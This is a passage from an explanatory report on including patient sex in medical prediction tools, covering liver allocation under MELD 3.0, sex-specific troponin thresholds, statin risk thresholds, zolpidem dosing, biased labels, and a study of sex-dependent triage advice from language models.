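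Height was the one factor that substantially reduced the gap. Among people of similar height, the difference in AUC fell to about 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. Height has no strong link to lung cancer, so it does not justify a difference in performance. Sybil's developers had already shown that the network can predict a person's sex, height and weight from a scan. Gaur and colleagues suspect that it uses some of this information as a shortcut, but they did not test this directly. The comparison by height also included few tall women, since only 6% of the women were taller than 68 inches, compared with 76% of the men.

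PanCan2b's gap has a different cause, and including sex probably contributed to it. The formula gives a woman about 1.8 times the odds of cancer of a man whose other inputs are the same. It ranked patients about equally well within each sex, but because women scored higher, it caught more of their cancers and raised more false alarms among them. When Gaur and colleagues lowered the threshold to catch 90% of all cancers, the formula correctly cleared 50% of men without cancer but only 37% of women without cancer. This difference could be reasonable if a nodule really is more likely to be cancer in a woman. Error rates alone can't show whether it is, because that depends on whether the predicted risks are well calibrated in each sex.

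Sybil's gap between women and men may not appear everywhere. Earlier studies found no difference in AUC between the sexes in another set of scans from the same trial or in screening data from two American hospitals. A hospital considering Sybil would therefore need to check how well the model performs for each sex in its own patients.

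## What happened to patients when sex was added?

Most studies of medical prediction models report only error rates, but in two cases researchers followed patients after a health system added sex to a rule that guides care. When the United States added sex to the score that ranks patients waiting for a liver, women received more transplants, at least at first, but the evidence on deaths is less clear. When ten Scottish hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, with a lower threshold for women, they identified many more women with damage, but the rate of further heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths among women with heart damage did not clearly fall over the next year.

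The liver score is a formula with a handful of inputs, and the heart test is a cut-off for one measurement, so neither is a modern machine-learning system. The results are still relevant, because even a neural network's output helps a patient only if it leads to effective treatment. They may apply less well to models that can already infer sex from other inputs.

### How women lost priority for a liver

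There are too few donated livers for everyone who needs one. Since 2002 the United States has ranked most patients by the Model for End-stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, which estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months. A higher score means higher priority. The original formula uses three blood tests:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin builds up when the liver fails, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine indicates how well the kidneys work. A later version, MELD-Na, added sodium in 2016.

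Creatinine is a waste product that muscles make and the kidneys remove, so a high level usually means that the kidneys are failing. But a person with little muscle makes less of it, and can have a normal level even with poor kidney function. Women have less muscle than men on average, so the same creatinine level tends to indicate worse kidney disease in a woman.

Wiering, Aigner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*, a study of the German waiting list from 2003 to 2017. Among transplant recipients not on dialysis, women had lower creatinine than men (0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL) but worse estimated kidney function. The researchers calculated that a man with the same kidney function as these women would have a creatinine of 1.19. The MELD formula treats any level below 1 as 1, so 0.94 adds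 no points to the score, while 1.19 adds 9.57 × ln(1.19), or about 1.7. Individual women typically lost one point and could lose up to three.

The estimate of kidney function is calculated from creatinine, age and sex, so it is not independent evidence that the women's kidneys were worse. Dialysis rates are better evidence. When they received a liver, 20.6% of the women were on dialysis, compared with 14.3% of the men, which suggests that women had to become sicker than men before getting a transplant.

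After Germany introduced MELD in December 2006, the transplant rate for women on the list fell from 0.89 to 0.77 times the rate for men. Creatinine explains only part of the gap. A small person often can't take a liver from a large donor, so surgeons turn down more of the livers offered to short patients, most of whom are women. Adjusting for height raised the ratio from 0.77 to 0.85. Men also received extra points more often through exceptions to the formula, mainly for liver cancer, which is more common in men.

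Women's lower access to transplants did not lead to more deaths among them on the German list. Within two years, 23.9% of the women and 24.3% of the men had died or become too ill for surgery. In the United States, women had lower access and were also more likely to die or become too ill for surgery.

### The 2023 change

In July 2023 the US transplant network replaced MELD-Na with MELD 3.0, which gives every female patient 1.33 extra points. The new formula also includes albumin, changes the weights of the other inputs, adds interactions between some of them, and caps creatinine at 3.0 mg/dL. Because these changes took effect together, before-and-after comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the sex term. The network also created a separate field for "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation", as Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reply*, a letter to a liver journal.

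A few points can change a patient's place in the queue while hardly changing the AUC, the usual measure of a model's performance. In *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, Tejedor, Bellón and colleagues (2024) applied MELD 3.0 to past patients in Toronto and Valencia. Compared with MELD-Na, it moved 14% of women and 6% of men into a higher priority category. The AUC for predicting death within 90 days rose only from 0.921 to 0.930, a difference that could be due to chance.

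### Did women receive more transplants?

Five analyses of US registry data compare patients before and after the change. Kwong, Schladt and colleagues, in *Liver Transplant Rates Have Equalized between Males and Females with MELD 3.0*, looked at six months on either side. AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* (2024), a press release from the American liver-disease association, gives Allison Kwong's later results for twelve months on either side. (Kwong helped to develop MELD 3.0.)

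Akabane, Imaoka and colleagues (2025) studied 11,795 candidates in *Has Sex-Based Disparity in Liver Transplantation Opportunities and Waitlist Mortality Improved*, and Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025) studied 60,159 in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*. In the most critical paper, *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap.

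| Analysis | Access to transplants, before → after | Deaths on the waiting list, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Kwong and colleagues | Transplants per 100 person-years: women 93 → 106, men 104 → 101 | Deaths or removals for being too ill, per 100 person-years: women 20.6 → 19.6, men 17.8 → 17.5 |
| AASLD | Women's share of transplants: 37.0% → 41.7% | Died or became too ill within 90 days: women 14.4% → 9.1%, men 9.9% → 7.7% |
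| Akabane and colleagues | Women's rate relative to men's: 0.88 → 0.93 | Women's risk relative to men's: 1.39 → 1.25 |
| Tanaka and colleagues | Women's odds relative to men's: up 36% at the change, up 18% three months later, then fading | Not reported |
| Di Napoli and colleagues | Not reported | Survival at 180 days: women 92.94% → 92.26%, men 93.89% → 92.77% |

Women's access to transplants clearly improved at first. All four analyses that measured access found an improvement, and in the six-month figures, women's transplant rate rose from below men's to slightly above it.

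It is less certain whether the gain lasted. Tanaka and colleagues compared the change in women's chances with the change in men's, which removes the effect of anything that helped both sexes equally, such as a larger supply of livers. In their model, women's advantage from the new score shrank until, by September 2024, women were worse off relative to men than before the change, with an odds ratio of 0.81. That figure is the end point of a fitted trend, usually the least reliable part, so the fading is more credible than its exact size. The fading is also compatible with the twelve-month results, since an average over the first year can look equal even if most of the gain came early. One possible explanation is that the extra points moved a backlog of waiting women to the front of the queue all at once, and fewer such women were left once they had received their transplants.

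Height seems to explain most of the remaining difference between women and men. Before the change, women's odds of a transplant were 0.86 times men's, but 1.01 times men's when Tanaka and colleagues adjusted for height. Among patients at least 166 cm tall, women still had somewhat lower odds than men, but the men in that group are probably taller on average, so height may explain some of that difference too.

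MELD 3.0 gives tall and short women the same 1.33 points and gives short men none, which illustrates the wider objection that sex is a crude proxy. Its developers considered height but judged that sex had the larger and more consistent effect. Di Napoli and colleagues cite another proposal, to give one or two extra points to the shortest 8% of women on the list. Extra points move a patient up the list, so she receives more offers and has a better chance of getting a liver small enough to fit.

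Among patients without exception points who received a liver under the new score, women had a median score of 29, compared with 26 for men. The sex term accounts for 1.33 points of that three-point difference. The rest suggests that women were still sicker than men at transplant.

### Did fewer women die waiting?

Deaths and removals for illness probably fell more among women than among men. In the twelve-month data, the gap between the sexes at 90 days narrowed from 4.5 percentage points to 1.4. In the six-month data, women's rate was still 19.6 per 100 person-years against 17.5 for men, so the figures don't fully support Kwong's statement that waitlist mortality was now the same for both. Akabane and colleagues found no statistically significant difference after the change, but they had fewer patients from that period, and their estimate of 1.25 was compatible with values from 0.98 to 1.57.

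Di Napoli and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, but their figures do not support it well. The gap in 180-day survival nearly halved, from 0.95 percentage points before the change to 0.51 after it. Survival fell for both sexes, but more for men. The paper reports that the remaining gap was highly significant (p < 0.0001), which is hard to reconcile with its margins of error. Women's survival of 92.26% lies well within the range for men, 91.79% to 93.76%. By the same margins, the narrowing of 0.44 points could also be due to chance, so the data do not show whether the change worked.

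Two other figures offered as evidence of failure do not measure the change. Women's 16% higher risk of death is an average across both periods. The 2.38-point difference in survival comes from patients aged 65 and over who joined the list at any time from 2017 to 2024.

The comparison has problems of design as well:

- **The dates.** The paper describes two groups of patients, each listed over 443 days. By the dates it gives, the first period lasted 324 days and the second 417. Unequal periods need not bias survival at 180 days, but the error makes the analysis harder to trust.
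- **Overlap.** The "before" group joined the list up to 14 July 2023, the day before the paper's start date for MELD 3.0. Anyone who joined after mid-January therefore reached the new system within 180 days, and this covers more than half of the listing period. That would tend to hide any effect of the change.
- **Removals.** The researchers stopped following patients on the day they left the list. If a woman became too ill for surgery on day 60 and died a week later, her death did not count. The analysis also can't give the new score credit for the years of life a woman gains from a transplant, because she leaves the list when she receives it.

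The expected effect was small. Before the change, a simulation by the score's developers predicted 7,788 deaths on the waiting list with MELD 3.0, compared with 7,850 with MELD-Na, a reduction of less than 1%. Even if the formula worked exactly as intended, an effect that small would be very hard to detect in the survival of about 27,000 patients.

### Replacing creatinine

Tejedor and colleagues object that MELD 3.0 adds points for sex but keeps creatinine, so it leaves the cause of the problem in place. A rival score, GEMA-Na, addresses the cause more directly by replacing creatinine with an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, developed at London's Royal Free Hospital. That estimate still uses creatinine and sex but combines them with other patient data, so the correction depends on how well a woman's kidneys work, whereas MELD 3.0 gives all women the same number of points.

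Rodríguez-Perálvarez, de la Rosa and colleagues (2024) compared the two scores in *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities*, using records of 6,071 patients listed for a liver transplant in Spain from 2016 to 2021. After adjustment for other differences, women were 57% more likely than men to die or become too ill for surgery within 90 days. Being female still predicted a worse outcome after the researchers accounted for MELD or MELD-Na, but not after they accounted for GEMA-Na or MELD 3.0. Among patients without tumours, GEMA-Na had a C-statistic of 0.753, compared with 0.726 for MELD 3.0.

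This evidence shows better prediction but does not establish that patients' health improved. The researchers also simulated who would have received a liver under each score, but they did not follow patients whom doctors had ranked by GEMA-Na. The best score may also vary between countries. *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems*, a German study, found that another revision, reMELD-Na, predicted survival best in women, and a version of MELD 3.0 without albumin predicted it best in men.

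### A lower heart-attack threshold for women

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and doctors use its level to help diagnose heart attacks. The usual threshold is the 99th centile, the level below which 99% of healthy people fall. With sensitive tests, that level is about twice as high in men as in women. A single threshold can therefore miss women whose troponin is abnormal for a woman but normal for a man.

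In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) followed patients with suspected heart attacks in Edinburgh. About a quarter of the women identified only by the lower, sex-specific threshold died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 4% of women whose troponin was normal. The study did not establish that identifying these women would improve their outcomes.

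The High-STEACS trial set out to test that. Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) report its results by sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. The trial included 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals, 47% of them women. At first, doctors used an older test with the same threshold for men and women, either 40 or 50 ng/l depending on the hospital. At randomly assigned times, the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test with thresholds of 16 ng/l for women and 34 ng/l for men. Laboratories ran both tests on everyone throughout but showed doctors only one result, so the researchers knew which patients the old test had missed.

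The new test and thresholds raised the number of women found to have heart damage from 3,521 to 4,991, a 42% increase. The number of men rose by 6%, from 5,068 to 5,369. About the same share of each sex now had detectable damage, 22% of women and 21% of men.

Specialists reviewed the records and agreed on a diagnosis for 1,270 of the newly identified women. Only 401 of these women (32%) had the classic kind of heart attack, in which a clot forms in a diseased artery. More than half had heart damage without a shortage of blood to the heart, and no randomised trial has shown how to treat that.

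The table covers patients with heart damage according to the new test, whether or not their doctors could see its result.

| Within this group | Women, old test in use | Women, new test in use | Men, old test in use | Men, new test in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) | 18% | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| Had a stent or bypass operation | 10% | 15% | 26% | 34% |
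| Started two anti-clotting drugs | 22% | 26% | 36% | 43% |
| Started a statin | 11% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year | 18% | 17% | 18% | 15% |

Women received more treatment after the switch, but so did men, few of whom had a new diagnosis, so the thresholds can't explain all of the increase. Women were still treated less than men, and the different mix of diagnoses does not fully account for the gap. Even among patients with a classic heart attack, 35% of women and 57% of men had a stent or bypass operation once the new test was in use.

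### Why outcomes did not improve

After adjustment for differences between patients, women's risk of another heart attack or cardiovascular death was 1.11 times as high with the new test as with the old one. The margin of error ran from 0.92 to 1.33, which rules out a large benefit across all women with heart damage but not a modest one for the women whose diagnosis changed. Those women accounted for only 195 of the 857 heart attacks and deaths in the whole group. If the new test had cut their risk by a fifth, the total would have fallen by less than 5%, too little for this comparison to detect. The trial's main analysis also found no reduction at one year in patients the new test had reclassified. A year may be too short for preventive drugs such as statins to show their full effect.

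Lee and colleagues think the most important reason is that women received less treatment. Doctors were particularly reluctant to treat patients whose troponin was only slightly raised, as it was in most of the newly identified women. Treatment may also have worked less well in women. Having a stent or bypass was associated with about 50% lower odds of a further heart attack or cardiovascular death in men, but only 10% lower odds in women. This comparison is weak evidence because doctors choose whom to treat, and the researchers could not fully adjust for the differences between treated and untreated patients. A third possible reason is that the women were on average seven years older than the men and more likely to die of something other than heart disease.

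The trial also can't separate the effect of the lower threshold from the effect of the more sensitive test. Some of the newly identified women had troponin above 26 ng/l, the new test's single threshold for both sexes, so the new test would have identified them without a sex-specific threshold. *Sex-specific effects of implementing a high-sensitivity troponin I assay*, a Swedish registry study, has the same limitation.

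Two newer trials should give a clearer answer. CODE-MI, in Canada, tests a lower threshold for women against the existing single one. BC Centre for Improved Cardiovascular Health's *Hs-cTn*, its registry entry, lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting. The Danish trial *DANSPOT* is introducing sex-specific thresholds in 22 of the country's 23 clinical centres. Neither seems to have published results on patients' health yet. NICE's *Recommendations for further research* also calls for studies of how these thresholds affect treatment and outcomes. (NICE advises the health service in England.)

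In August 2026, four cardiology societies issued a new definition of a heart attack that uses sex-specific troponin limits to define heart damage (Nedungadi, 2026, *Top Things to Know*). L. Kristen Newby, one of the chairs, says in the American College of Cardiology's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) that the aim is to avoid bias and underdiagnosis in women. That aim is reasonable even without proof of better survival, since a woman with heart damage has an interest in knowing about it. The definition could also make diagnoses more accurate labels for future prediction models. But doctors whom Favaro (2026) interviewed for *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms* see the next challenge as making sure women are properly investigated and treated.

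### From score to outcome

Adding sex to the liver score affected care quickly because the transplant network uses the score to decide who is offered an organ, so doctors did not have to be persuaded to act on it. Immediately after the change, women's chances of being among the first five patients offered a liver rose by 25% relative to men's, according to Tanaka and colleagues. But an offer helps only if the liver fits, and the new formula did not make a fit more likely. Because a transplant can save the life of someone with a failing liver, the extra transplants probably prolonged some women's lives, though waiting-list data cannot show how many.

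In the heart trial, doctors received the result and were free to decide what to do next. The lower threshold changed the diagnosis for many women, but about three-quarters of women with heart damage still had no angiogram. Some did not need one, but the others lost the benefit of a more accurate diagnosis before treatment began. Treatment may also have been less effective for the women who received it, because their heart damage often had a different cause.

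A model that detects more women with a disease is therefore most likely to improve their health if its output leads directly to care and that care works for the additional women it detects. A hospital could check this by recording how many patients the model flags, how many of them are treated, and how they fare afterwards, separately for women and men.

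## When is including sex not enough, or a mistake?

Giving a model the patient's sex does not by itself lead to good decisions. When a disease is less common in women, a single treatment threshold misses a larger share of the women who will get it than of the men, even if the predicted risks are correct for both sexes. Sex can also be a poor substitute for what matters, such as body weight. If doctors under-diagnose women, a model that receives sex will reproduce that pattern more closely than one that doesn't. Language models, which work from a written description of the patient, sometimes give different advice when only the stated sex changes. In several of these cases, it is unclear whether the difference is an error.

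### One threshold and two base rates

Doctors use cardiovascular risk scores to decide which healthy people should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The scores estimate a person's chance of a heart attack, stroke or similar event in the next ten years. American guidelines use the pooled cohort equations with a treatment threshold of 7.5%, and British guidelines use QRISK3 with a threshold of 10%.

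Elliott, Bodinier and colleagues (2024), in *Sex inequalities in cardiovascular risk prediction*, tested both scores on 121,724 men and 182,632 women in UK Biobank, none of whom had cardiovascular disease or took cholesterol-lowering drugs at the start. They recalibrated the scores to the British data and built new models for each sex, choosing predictors from a long list of blood tests, medical history and genetic risk. They made all the predictions separately for women and men, so they took sex fully into account.

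| Model | C-statistic, women | C-statistic, men | Threshold | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled cohort equations | 0.69 | 0.67 | 7.5% | 24.0% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| QRISK3 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 10% | 16.8% | 53.7% | 58.5% |
| New models | 0.72 | 0.71 | 7.5% | 33.4% | 68.2% | 55.7% |
| New models | 0.72 | 0.71 | 10% | 20.2% | 52.3% | 55.7% |

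Every model ranked women at least as well as men, yet at the usual thresholds every model missed most of the women who went on to have an event. Choosing the best variables for each sex helped only a little. At 7.5%, the gap in sensitivity was 41 points with the standard score and 35 with the new models. (Follow-up lasted about twelve years, so some of the missed events probably happened after the ten years that the scores cover.)

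Much of the gap comes from women's lower base rate. During the study, 9.8% of the men and 5.0% of the women had an event. The lower rate puts most women's predicted risks below the threshold, even among women who later have an event. This happens even with a perfect model, as shown by an invented example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, in which the women's risk at each level is half the men's.

| Level of risk | People of each sex | Risk, men | Men who have an event | Risk, women | Women who have an event |
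|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 4% | 20 | 2% | 10 |
| Medium | 300 | 10% | 30 | 5% | 15 |
| High | 200 | 20% | 40 | 10% | 20 |

With a threshold of 7.5%, doctors treat the men at medium and high risk, who have 70 of the men's 90 events (78%). Among women, they treat only those at high risk, who have 20 of the 45 events (44%). Yet every predicted risk is correct, and the AUC is almost the same for both sexes (0.68 for women and 0.69 for men). Lowering the women's threshold to 5% raises their sensitivity to 78%, but it also increases the number of women who take the drug from 200 to 500.

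Elliott and colleagues cite two American studies with similar results. In 3,685 people from the Framingham study, the pooled cohort equations were less sensitive in women at all but the oldest ages. Among 1,685 people who had a heart attack by age 50, the score would have identified women about half as often as men. With a 5% threshold for women, it would have identified similar shares of both.

### Should women have a lower threshold?

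Elliott and colleagues argue that any review of these calculators should consider separate thresholds for women and men, because the current ones make women less likely to receive preventive treatment. Of the 2,734 women in their test data who had an event, the standard score identified about 660 at the 7.5% threshold and 1,370 at 5%.

The case against separate thresholds is that a single one treats people with the same risk in the same way. If the threshold were 5% for women and 7.5% for men, a woman with a 6% risk would be offered a statin and a man with the same risk would not, even if the drug would help them equally. A 7.5% threshold implies that missing one event is about 12 times as bad as treating one person unnecessarily, and a 5% threshold implies that it is 19 times as bad. Anyone who wants both thresholds has to explain why this trade-off differs by sex. It might differ if, for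 example, heart attacks were more often fatal in women or the drug had fewer side effects in women.

A lower threshold also brings more unnecessary treatment. At a 5% threshold, the standard score identified 9.5 women without an event for every woman who had one, while at 7.5% it identified 5.7 men without an event for every man who had one.

Unequal sensitivity is therefore a weak reason for separate thresholds when the predicted risks are accurate. A better reason would be evidence that women with a risk between 5% and 7.5% gain more from treatment than they lose. But if the same is true of men at that risk, the threshold should fall for everyone. The American and British guidelines already note that lower thresholds would probably be beneficial. Elliott and colleagues measured the scores' errors, not the effects of treatment, and they call for cost–benefit analysis before anyone changes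 the thresholds.

This objection does not apply to the lower troponin threshold for women, because the same troponin level can mean different things in women and men, unlike a well-calibrated risk of 6%.

### Sex as a stand-in for something else

Other critics object to the sex variable itself. In *Why "sex as a biological variable" conflicts with precision medicine initiatives* (2022), DiMarco, Zhao and colleagues argue that a binary category is too crude for a field that aims to fit care to the individual. They want precision medicine to replace sex with more exact measures, just as leaders of the US National Institutes of Health have argued that it should replace race with measures of ancestry, environment and habits.

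Some researchers argue that including sex is not enough, mainly because "sex" covers several things that do not always go together. Chromosomes usually fall into distinct categories, but hormone levels vary continuously and change with age, diet and medication. Researchers should therefore work out which of these matters for their question and measure it. For example, *Transcending the Male–Female Binary in Biomedical Research* suggests that researchers studying whether the hormone estradiol protects against sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could give estradiol and test its effect directly instead of only comparing males with females. Pape, Miyagi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sex contextualism in laboratory research* that sex is a way of classifying people and is not in itself a causal mechanism.

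A comparison by sex can also hide large differences within each sex. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers attributed men's higher death rate to biology. But DiMarco and colleagues point out that Black women in the United States died at higher rates than white men.

In *Sex Trouble*, Albert and Delano (2022) apply similar criticism to medical machine learning and describe three common mistakes. "Sex confusion" is failing to establish what the sex field in a data set records. "Sex obsession" is assuming that sex assigned at birth is the relevant variable for most purposes. "Sex/gender slippage" is treating sex and gender as the same thing.

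Some evidence suggests that the confusion is common. Deb and colleagues found 84 calculators on MDCalc with a sex or gender field, and all of them offered only two options. Of the 70 original studies that explicitly mentioned sex or gender, 55 took the information from health records and only 13 asked the patients. A record may hold a patient's legal sex, which can differ from the sex assigned at birth and gives no direct information about hormones or anatomy.

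Another objection to separate models for women and men is that people are likely to read the results as proof of a biological cause, even when the developers claim only to make predictions, and so overlook social factors. Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Sex in the medical machine*, drawing on three examples from Alzheimer's research. This concern about interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the models predict badly.

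A practical reason to use the M/F field anyway is that it costs nothing and is in almost every record, while muscle mass and hormone levels usually aren't recorded. *Navigating the paradigm shift of sex inclusive preclinical research and lessons learnt* accepts that researchers will need to go beyond two categories. But it argues that most of them currently aim to make their results apply more widely, and that finding sex differences is a step toward finer measures.

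Developers of a prediction model can partly test the disagreement. A variable can improve predictions without being a cause, so they can add the direct measurement and check whether sex still helps. They can drop sex if it doesn't, but if it does, it carries information that the measurement lacks. Using sex alone is riskiest when people of the same sex vary widely, as with the liver score that gives tall women extra points and short men none.

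### The disputed dose of zolpidem

The sleeping drug zolpidem, sold as Ambien, is a standard example of why sex matters in medicine. Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues (2023), in *Making a 'sex-difference fact'*, trace how it became one after the FDA lowered the recommended dose for women in 2013. Zolpidem is also a good test of the argument about proxies, because researchers still disagree about what sex is a proxy for in this case and whether the sex difference matters.

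The FDA was worried about people driving the morning after taking the drug. Its *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013) reports that blood levels above about 50 ng/mL appear to impair driving enough to raise the risk of an accident. In trials with about 250 women and 250 men, 15% of the women and 3% of the men were still above that level eight hours after a 10 mg dose. The agency told manufacturers to lower the recommended dose for women from 10 mg to 5 mg, explaining that women eliminate the drug more slowly.

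The FDA also asked doctors in the notice to consider 5 mg for men, so the women's dose is not always half the men's, although people often describe it that way. The starting dose in the final labels, which FDA (2013) announced that May, is 5 mg for women and either 5 or 10 mg for men. Doctors can raise the lower dose to 10 mg if it does not work.

The percentages correspond to roughly 38 women and 8 men with high blood levels. A model that classified all women as at risk and all men as not at risk would catch about 38 of these 46 people, a sensitivity of about 83%. But it would also flag about 212 women whose levels were below 50 ng/mL. Sex is clearly related to blood level, but it predicts an individual's level only roughly.

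Body weight is the obvious alternative, since women weigh less on average, but the evidence conflicts:

- *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019) reports that women cleared the drug 35% more slowly than men (236 against 364 mL per minute) and that weight did not explain the difference.
- *Gender differences in pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics of zolpidem following sublingual administration* (2014) found that women's total exposure to the drug was 40–50% higher, and that weight explained this only in part.
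- *Effect of CYP3A4 metabolism on sex differences in the pharmacokinetics and pharmacodynamics*, a study of 30 people, found 30% higher exposure in women and considers lower body weight a more plausible cause than slower breakdown by the liver enzyme it examined.
- Boulicault, Gompers and colleagues (2025), in *Three maxims for countering sex essentialism in scientific research*, state that the difference in clearance is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for weight.

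The loss of statistical significance does not show that the difference is zero, especially in small studies. Weight probably explains some of the difference, but there is no good basis for saying it explains all of it. Hormones may also contribute. The Society for Women's Health Research (SWHR) attributes women's slower clearance to estrogen's effect on liver enzymes. Olubodun, Ochs and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmacokinetic properties of zolpidem in elderly and young adults*, raise the possibility that testosterone speeds up clearance in men. If either explanation is right, a hormone level might predict clearance better than the M/F field does, but few doctors would order a blood test before prescribing a sleeping pill.

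It is also uncertain whether the higher blood levels harm women. *Zolpidem and Gender* reviewed the evidence and found no impairment in either sex in road tests eight hours after a standard 10 mg dose. It also found that no clinical trial had shown a difference between women and men in side effects or in how well the drug worked. It concludes that the lower dose has no scientific support and may leave women's insomnia undertreated. *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem*, a South Korean study, notes that no other country had lowered the starting dose for women.

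The FDA had some basis for its caution, since driving-simulator and laboratory results linked blood levels to impairment. But starting everyone on 5 mg and raising the dose if necessary would avoid much of the dispute, and the agency's own notice says that 5 mg is enough for many men. Doctors would then adjust the dose to each patient's reaction instead of guessing that reaction from sex.

### A stroke score without sex

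The CHA2DS2-VASc score shows that removing sex sometimes changes very little. It gives patients with atrial fibrillation two points each for a previous stroke and for being 75 or older, and one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease, being 65 to 74, and being female. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines replaced it with CHA2DS2-VA, the same score without the point for sex.

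The earlier European guidelines recommended anti-clotting drugs from two points for men and three for women. A 70-year-old man with high blood pressure scored two and a woman of the same age with high blood pressure scored three, so the guidelines recommended treating both. Under the new score, both have two points and the threshold is two for everyone. Doctors who followed the earlier guidelines correctly would make the same decision now, because the higher threshold for women cancelled their extra point.

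The society's reasons for dropping the extra point for female sex included that being female changes stroke risk mainly in combination with age, and that the point complicated practice and left out transgender and non-binary patients. The simpler score also prevents doctors from mistakenly applying the men's threshold to a woman and treating her when she has only one other risk factor. However, it may estimate risk less accurately in older women. When Deb and colleagues searched MDCalc in May 2025, the site still listed the version with sex.

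### When the labels are biased

Including sex can do harm if the labels are less accurate for women than for men. Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men have a disease, but doctors diagnose 90% of the men with the disease and 60% of the women with it, so 18% of men and 12% of women have a recorded diagnosis. A model that uses sex as an input will predict those figures, so its estimate for women will be 8 points too low. With equal numbers of women and men, a model without sex will predict 15% for everyone. Its estimate for women will be 5 points too low, though its estimate for men will be less accurate than that of the model with sex.

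Leaving sex out does not always help. If only 5% of women had the disease, the records would show it in 3% of them. The model with sex would predict 3% for women, which is 2 points too low, but the model without it would predict 10.5% for everyone, which is 5.5 points too high for women. The right choice depends on how common the disease actually is in each sex, and a developer cannot learn that from biased records, even by checking performance by sex.

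In the Scottish troponin trial, the old test found heart damage in about 16% of the women and 20% of the men, but this gap disappeared with the new test and its sex-specific thresholds. A model trained on the old results would have wrongly learned that women with suspected heart attacks were less likely than men to have heart damage.

Labels based on treatment are at risk too, as in the example of opioids and pain. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (O'Malley, 2026) reviewed English-language studies from 2018 to 2023 that measured differences in the care of women and men. Of 38 studies based on past patients' records, 33 found a statistically significant difference, as did 25 of the 29 that adjusted for several factors at once.

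These counts do not measure how often medicine treats women unfairly. A difference can favour either sex, and some differences are appropriate because the patients' conditions differ. Studies of past records can rarely adjust for everything that influenced a doctor's decision. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a difference than a null result, and a count of significant results does not show how large the differences were. The review gives developers good reason to check treatment labels for bias, but it is not good evidence that any particular label is biased.

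Bias can also come from who is included in the data. Boulicault and colleagues describe how women in the United States were more likely to be tested for COVID-19 even when they were not ill, partly because more of them worked in health care. Suppose 10,000 women and 10,000 men were infected and 100 of each died, but testing found 5,000 of the infected women and only 2,500 of the infected men. If every death was recorded, the death rate among known cases would be 2% for women and 4% for men. A model trained on known cases would predict twice the risk of death for men, although the true risks were equal.

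Boulicault and colleagues cite an analysis of drug side effects reported to the FDA in which most of the apparent sex differences were close to zero once researchers accounted for how many women and men took each drug. Yet many papers state that women have side effects up to twice as often as men.

### Language models

The text given to a language model usually mentions the patient's sex, which may affect the model's answer, and there is no separate M/F field for a developer to add or remove. To test for an effect, researchers give the model the same case twice and change only the sex.

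In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini in this way. The imaginary patient had two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, which together suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Wong ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often the models recommended going to an emergency department instead of making a doctor's appointment.

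| Model | Woman, 25 | Man, 25 | Woman, 38 | Man, 38 | Woman, 65 | Man, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% | 33% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7% | 67% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

All three models recommended an emergency department significantly more often for 25-year-old men than for 25-year-old women. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a young woman could have changed the advice in almost every run by claiming to be a man. If the emergency department is the right place for her, the model fails the envy-freeness test for personalised models.

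Wong attributes this to the models settling on a diagnosis typical of young women, idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure in the skull without a known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women, mainly those of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it outside hospital, while a possible brain tumour needs an urgent scan.

The results only partly fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the condition for every 25-year-old of either sex, but its answers for men differed in that 97% also listed a possible mass. It diagnosed the condition in 87% of the 38-year-old women and still sent all of them to an emergency department. Wong did not vary the diagnosis independently of the patient's sex, so the study can't establish that the diagnosis caused the difference in advice.

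It is also uncertain whether the advice for women was wrong. If a harmless-looking headache in a young woman has a likely explanation other than a tumour, a tumour is less probable, and a doctor could reasonably take that into account. Wong objects that this other condition can itself cause permanent loss of vision, so the symptoms are urgent whatever the diagnosis. The objection is strong, but Wong did not ask clinicians to judge the cases, and many of the answers that recommended an appointment for women also called for urgent or prompt assessment. The study also covers only one set of symptoms. Repeating it 30 times shows how consistent a model is on those symptoms, but doesn't show whether it would respond the same way to others, such as chest pain.

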